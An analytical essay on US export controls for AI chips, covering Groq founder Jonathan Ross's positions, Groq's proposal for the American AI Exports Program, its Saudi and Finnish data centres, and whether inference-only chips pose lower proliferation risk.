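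The Maginot comparison is therefore only half right. The German army mostly went around the French fortifications, whereas Chinese companies both avoided the chip controls by renting and broke them by using smuggled chips. The new rule on renting does little about smuggling unless BIS can also find out where chips go. In December 2026 the Senate Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott, complained of both smuggling and "remote access workarounds" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). According to the commentator Nick Patience, Huang acknowledged for the first time at the same hearing that smugglers were taking Nvidia chips into China. Nvidia now requires some foreign cloud providers to run software that tracks its chips.

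### Whether controls can work

Ross's position in 2025 was close to that of Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who both wanted the government to keep and enforce the controls. In an essay published the same month as Ross's interview, Amodei argued that DeepSeek's success did not show that the controls had failed. He expected the most powerful AI systems to need millions of chips, far more than smugglers could easily supply. On this view, the controls are worth having even if some chips get through, because they limit the size of the systems China can build. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would benefit if they had fewer chips.

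Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had the opposite commercial interest. "Export control was a failure," he said in May 2025 (Dyos, *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips*, 2025). He argued that Chinese researchers would use their own chips instead: "They will use the second-best" (SiliconANGLE, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang criticizes US curbs on AI chip sales*, 2025). But he has also said that China should not have Nvidia's most advanced chips, Blackwell and Rubin (Wccftech, *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang Draws a Hard Line on China*). His dispute with supporters of controls is largely over which chips to restrict.

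Kumar (2025), in *China does not need Nvidia chips in the AI war*, goes further and argues that controls only pushed China to build its own AI industry. Grey-market prices are evidence against the title's claim, at least so far. But China restricted imports of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, after Washington allowed its sale again in July 2025. A government desperate for compute would not have done that, so Beijing evidently sees some value in making its companies buy Chinese chips.

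This objection is more serious for Ross than for Amodei. If the next few years matter most, as Amodei believes, delaying China is worthwhile even if it makes Chinese chipmakers stronger later. Ross was mainly concerned with which country would supply everyone else. Tightening the controls keeps American chips from Chinese developers, but it also guarantees Chinese chipmakers a large home market, from which they could begin to export. Ross's case for tighter controls does not address this trade-off.

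He seems to have said nothing publicly about export controls since joining Nvidia. The published summary of his July 2026 interview, *Leaving Google, Founding Groq & Building the Future of AI*, covers the Nvidia deal, chip design, leadership and AI agents, but not China or the controls. His silence doesn't show that he has changed his mind. In January 2025 he ran a company that already tried to turn Chinese users away, and tighter limits on GPUs would have mainly affected Nvidia, which now employs him.

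## Exporting American AI systems to allies

In an October 2025 op-ed, Ross calls for America to sell the "American AI stack", meaning US chips, servers, cloud services, models and applications offered together as a working system. He argues that most countries have no AI data centre and that state-backed rivals will finance one if America holds back. He adds that exports would strengthen alliances and bring in money at home. The op-ed does not mention export controls.

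His figures of fewer than 40 countries with such data centres and more than 150 without are close to a count by University of Oxford researchers that *The New York Times* published in June 2025, which found AI data centres in 32 countries. That would leave about 160 of the United Nations' 193 members with none. The researchers looked at what large cloud companies offer their customers, so a country missing from the list might still have a government or university machine. Its businesses can also rent inference from abroad, so the gap in where servers are located, though real, does not measure who can use AI.

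The rivals were also less ready than Ross suggested, at least in hardware. In spring 2025 the Institute for Progress (IFP) estimated that Huawei's newest chip had about 60% of the inference performance of an H100. IFP thought Huawei might have parts for about a million of these chips, and expected Chinese AI firms to want far more than it could make. China could offer other countries loans and free models, but it had few good chips to spare. Ross's warning makes more sense as a forecast for later in the decade, when Chinese chipmakers may have caught up with domestic demand.

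Ross's argument about money works better for Groq than for the country. In July 2025 he said that Nvidia and AMD were already building every GPU their supply chains allowed, according to a machine-made summary, TBPN Digest's *Groq CEO Jonathan Ross* (2025). If every GPU would sell anyway, shipping one to Kenya takes it from another customer without increasing total sales. Groq's chips needed no high-bandwidth memory, so they would have added to the supply.

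Ross also suggests that exports would help pay down the national debt. If they raised American chip sales by $30 billion and half of that was profit, corporate tax at 21% would bring in about $3 billion, against a debt of about $38 trillion.

### The export programme

President Trump had already ordered something similar. Executive Order 14320, of 23 July 2025, gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up a programme promoting "full-stack" American AI packages abroad, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*. In a Groq (2025) press release the same day, Ross praised the administration's AI Action Plan for recognising the importance of "deploying AI compute fast, securely, and at scale". Commerce launched the programme on the deadline, 21 October, four days after Ross's op-ed.

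Filling the catalogue took another year. Commerce invited proposals in April 2026 and had received 78 by July, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). IANS (2026) reported in *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* that this was three times what officials had expected, and that they warned they had too few staff for the work. On 16 November, nearly 16 months after the order, Commerce named the first 33 consortia. The administration now calls AI "Super Intelligence", so the scheme is now called the American SI Exports Program.

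A consortium's package has to cover every layer, from hardware and data to models, security and applications. Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, explains that American diplomats then offer it to foreign buyers from a "menu". Chosen packages get faster export-control reviews and priority referrals for federal financing. This financing is the closest the programme comes to matching the rival loans that worry Ross. However, a referral does not guarantee a loan, and Pillsbury (2026) notes only that designated packages may receive one.

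Being listed in the AI exports programme does not guarantee sales, and some sales might have happened without it. In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) urged the administration to use the programme as economic statecraft rather than simply approve deals that industry would pursue anyway. Such deals can be hard to identify. Salesforce, which leads one of the 33 consortia, says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries, and its package runs on its existing cloud. If one of those governments buys more next year, nobody will be able to tell how much the programme contributed.

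The U.S. government also decides on large sales country by country. In November 2026 it agreed to let Qatar buy tens of billions of dollars of advanced chips, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Qatar can afford them and is not one of the poorer governments Ross had in mind.

### Groq's plan

*Advancing the American AI Stack*, a Groq paper with no named author, sets out how the company wanted the programme to work. One copy on Groq's website is headed "December 2025". That date fits the paper's contents, which cite business deals from October 2025 and respond to questions that Commerce published that month. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2025) asked for answers by 28 November, while Mondaq (2025) gives a deadline of 13 December. The paper therefore followed Ross's op-ed, and its opening repeats the op-ed's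 almost word for word. Ross was still chief executive, but the detailed proposals are not in the op-ed and may not be his.

If Kenya's health ministry wanted a system to transcribe consultations and answer nurses' questions in Swahili, Groq's plan would let it choose from companies Commerce had already certified, such as a chip company, a server maker and a software firm, each certified for its own component. The chosen companies would form a consortium for the project under a certified American leader and register it with Commerce without waiting for approval. A Kenyan company that owned the building would have to disclose its owners and name a certified US partner to oversee operations.

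The consortium then applies for a licence. Its chips will only run finished models, so the application goes on a faster track for inference-only systems. Senior executives sign a standard form covering who owns the system, who operates it and what it is for. BIS gives conditional approval and the servers ship. The consortium can later make minor updates without another licence. It renews its declarations every year and reports any incidents, and BIS can audit the system and revoke the approval.

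Throughout this time, an American company supervises the system and manages its configuration, access controls, maintenance and security updates. Suppose that in the third year the ministry finds that a Chinese open-weight model handles Swahili better and wants to switch. Groq does not say who would decide, but the ministry would probably have to ask the American company, because it controls the configuration.

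Commerce began with a more rigid design than Groq wanted. Its "pre-set" consortia are standing teams that offer the full stack, each with a lead company, or "anchor member", according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *Commerce Calls for Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026). Groq had warned that fixing in advance which companies could work together would weaken competition. Commerce also planned "on-demand" consortia, which the U.S. Department of Commerce says form around a particular deal and supply only the layers it needs. These are much closer to Groq's idea, and applications for them opened on 30 November 2026.

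### Groq in Saudi Arabia

Groq's data centre in Dammam, Saudi Arabia, is the closest real example, although it came before the plan. Groq built it with Aramco Digital, a subsidiary of the state-owned oil company. In February 2025 Saudi Arabia committed $1.5 billion to expand it, and Groq told Reuters that the money would arrive during that year. Because the Saudis were paying Groq, the deal is poor evidence on whether America can compete with Chinese loans in countries that can't pay.

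Accounts of how fast Groq built the site differ. According to Groq's *Saudi Arabia Announces $1.5 Billion Expansion to Fuel AI-powered Economy* (2025), the cluster came online in eight days in December 2024. Ross gave 51 days in a LinkedIn post quoted in DCD's *Groq secures $1.5bn from Saudi Arabia to expand AI inference infrastructure*, and again in his July interview, for roughly 20,000 chips. The chip count is less certain because it comes from the machine-made summary. Both timelines can be true if the 51 days cover the whole project and the eight days only the installation.

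Either figure is fast, but neither shows how long the licences took. Groq's chips are subject to US export controls, and the company said it had the licences it needed for Dammam, according to The Star's *AI chip startup Groq secures $1.5 billion commitment from Saudi Arabia* (2025). Groq complains in its paper that a six-month licensing delay can mean exporting "yesterday's technology". That may well happen, but Groq got its best-known export approved through the ordinary licensing system.

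Groq largely kept control of the site. Sunny Madra, then its chief operating officer, said that Groq operated the cluster through a partnership with Aramco Digital and Humain, a Saudi AI company, and that it served customers in Asia, Europe and the Middle East (TBPN Digest's *Groq COO Sunny Madra on the White House AI dinner* (2025)). The site was also meant to support ALLaM, an Arabic language model from the Saudi government's AI authority. Saudi Arabia supplied the money and the location, while an American company ran the machines and sold much of their output abroad.

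In that sense, Dammam already met Groq's standard for US supervision. But within weeks of the paper's date, Ross and most of Groq's staff left for Nvidia. Groq's plan depends on the supervisor staying competent for as long as the system runs. The paper has no provision for a supervisor that loses its engineers or changes hands, so a Saudi official reading it in January 2026 would have had reason to ask what would happen in that case.

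Humain, owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, has since bought from Groq's larger competitors. AMD's chips were serving customers in Saudi Arabia by September 2026, and Humain, AMD and Cisco plan to add up to 250 megawatts from 2027, according to Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026). In October, Humain added 84 megawatts of Nvidia systems, 50 of them for an unnamed American customer (The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan*, 2026). Ross would be glad that all of this hardware is American. But about 60% of the Nvidia capacity will go to an American company, and Ross already calls the US "compute-rich", so that share does little for countries that have no compute.

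Groq's first European data centre, in Helsinki, took less than a month from decision to operation, according to the July summary. Ross attributed the speed to simple equipment. Groq's chips connect to one another without separate network switches and need only air cooling, and Groq used infrastructure a generation old to avoid debugging anything new. These are advantages for a country that wants working AI soon and has few specialists. The summary doesn't give the Helsinki site's size, so its timeline can't be compared directly with Dammam's.

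### Whether inference chips are safer to export

Groq justifies the faster licence track by citing the "lower proliferation risk" of inference-only systems. To qualify, a system would need technical controls that prevent large-scale training. These controls would leave a gap, because training is not the only way to use chips to build a better model.

IFP argues that developers need inference to build AI models, because it produces the examples for distillation and the attempts for reinforcement learning. Reasoning models also use extra inference to improve their answers. IFP was writing about sales of Nvidia's H20 to China. The H20 is slow at training but 20% faster than the banned H100 at inference. IFP did not discuss Groq or exports to allies.

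The argument still applies to Groq's safeguard. DeepSeek trained the smaller versions of R1 on about 800,000 sample answers. If the answers averaged 5,000 tokens each, they totalled 4 billion tokens, which a data centre generating 100,000 tokens a second could produce in about 11 hours. The operator could then send the text to a training cluster anywhere in the world. Limiting training in the first data centre would not prevent this, because the training would happen elsewhere.

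Ross himself has argued that inference is valuable. "I can actually spend more to make my product better on each query," he said on 20VC in September 2025, according to Founderboat's write-up. He also bet that OpenAI's revenue would almost double within a month if it had twice the inference compute. He was talking about business, but extra inference would also improve a model that looks for flaws in software or plans a military operation. If the improvement is that large, it is hard to call the chips that supply the inference low-risk.

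However, IFP's proposed controls would be poorly suited to Groq's chips. One would restrict data-centre chips packaged with high-bandwidth memory, which Groq's LPU did not have. The other would limit memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read its memory, and might cover the LPU, but only if the limit included memory on the chip itself. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) eased its review of some chip sales to China in January, it set a ceiling on DRAM bandwidth. GPUs use DRAM, which is separate from the processor, but the LPU did not, so its DRAM bandwidth would be zero however fast it ran.

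Groq is right that an inference-only data centre can't create a leading model by itself. The Kenyan nurses pose no threat, but that is because of who they are, and the risk would also be low if the ministry used GPUs. A faster track for trusted customers would make more sense than one for a type of chip. The November 2026 rule on remote access comes closer to this, since it counts the compute that Chinese companies receive whether they train models or run them.

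### Whether allies would accept supervision

A country that buys American servers and runs an open-weight model on them at home normally controls its own system. Groq's plan would take away much of that control, and Groq is inconsistent about how long this would last. It calls for supervision "throughout the deployment lifecycle" in one place but stresses "critical early deployment phases" in another. Many governments would accept an American company setting up their system and training the staff, but far fewer would want one deciding in year eight who may log in to a health ministry's computers. Such long-term supervision is also hard to reconcile with Ross's op-ed, which presents openness as a selling point of the American stack.

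In the July interview, Ross argued that countries were turning to Groq mainly because they could not get GPUs, and less because they wanted to keep their data at home. If so, they may well accept supervision in order to get chips soon. But when the shortage ends, a government that accepted American terms for lack of alternatives will reconsider them. The supervisor would then have to be useful enough that the government wants to keep it.

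The Biden administration had tried to limit the number of chips instead. Its AI Diffusion Rule, published in January 2025, sorted countries into three tiers, as CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes. Eighteen close allies could buy chips freely, while China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes could buy none. Most of the rest, including Saudi Arabia, India, Israel, Switzerland and Poland, were each limited to 49,901 H100-equivalents through 2027. Companies from these countries could apply for a higher limit, rising to about 320,000 by the end of 2027, if they met strict security requirements and cut supply-chain ties with China.

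Groq's first Saudi cluster would have been well within the Saudi limit of 50,000 H100s. By Groq's published figures, an LPU performs up to 750 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so 20,000 of them equal about 7,600 H100s on the government's measure, or 15% of the limit. Humain's 84 megawatts of Nvidia systems would have exceeded it, since that is enough power for about 60,000 H100s, and newer chips do more with the same electricity. The limit would also have allowed fewer chips as they improved. CSIS calculates that 50,000 H100s equal about 13,000 of Nvidia's GB300s.

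The limit's one real merit as a barrier to smuggling was that it did not depend on catching anyone. Megaspeed, the Singaporean company suspected of diverting chips, imported nearly three times as many as the rule would have allowed a single country without special approval. Groq's plan relies on honest declarations and audits, and smugglers have already fooled inspectors with copied serial numbers. Constant supervision by an American operator would make that much harder, but only in data centres that join the programme, and a smuggler's front company would buy its servers outside it.

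The limits would have mainly hurt countries that had done nothing wrong. Poland and the Baltic states, among America's most loyal partners, were on the restricted list. CSIS warned that restricted countries might respond by building modest AI stacks outside Washington's control or by relying on open-weight models, where China was strong. The rule encouraged the use of open-weight models because it controlled the parameters of advanced closed models but exempted published ones.

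The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before any of this could happen, and formally rescinded it in November 2026, noting that the government had never enforced it (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026). Under the replacement, exporters need licences for five countries with a high risk of diversion, and other countries may face import restrictions or tighter chip controls if they tolerate evasion. This suits someone who wants to sell to allies, as Ross did, better than a limit on nearly everyone. It doesn't restrict sales to Poland, but it gives American inspectors more work, because they now have to notice when a new country becomes a smuggling route.
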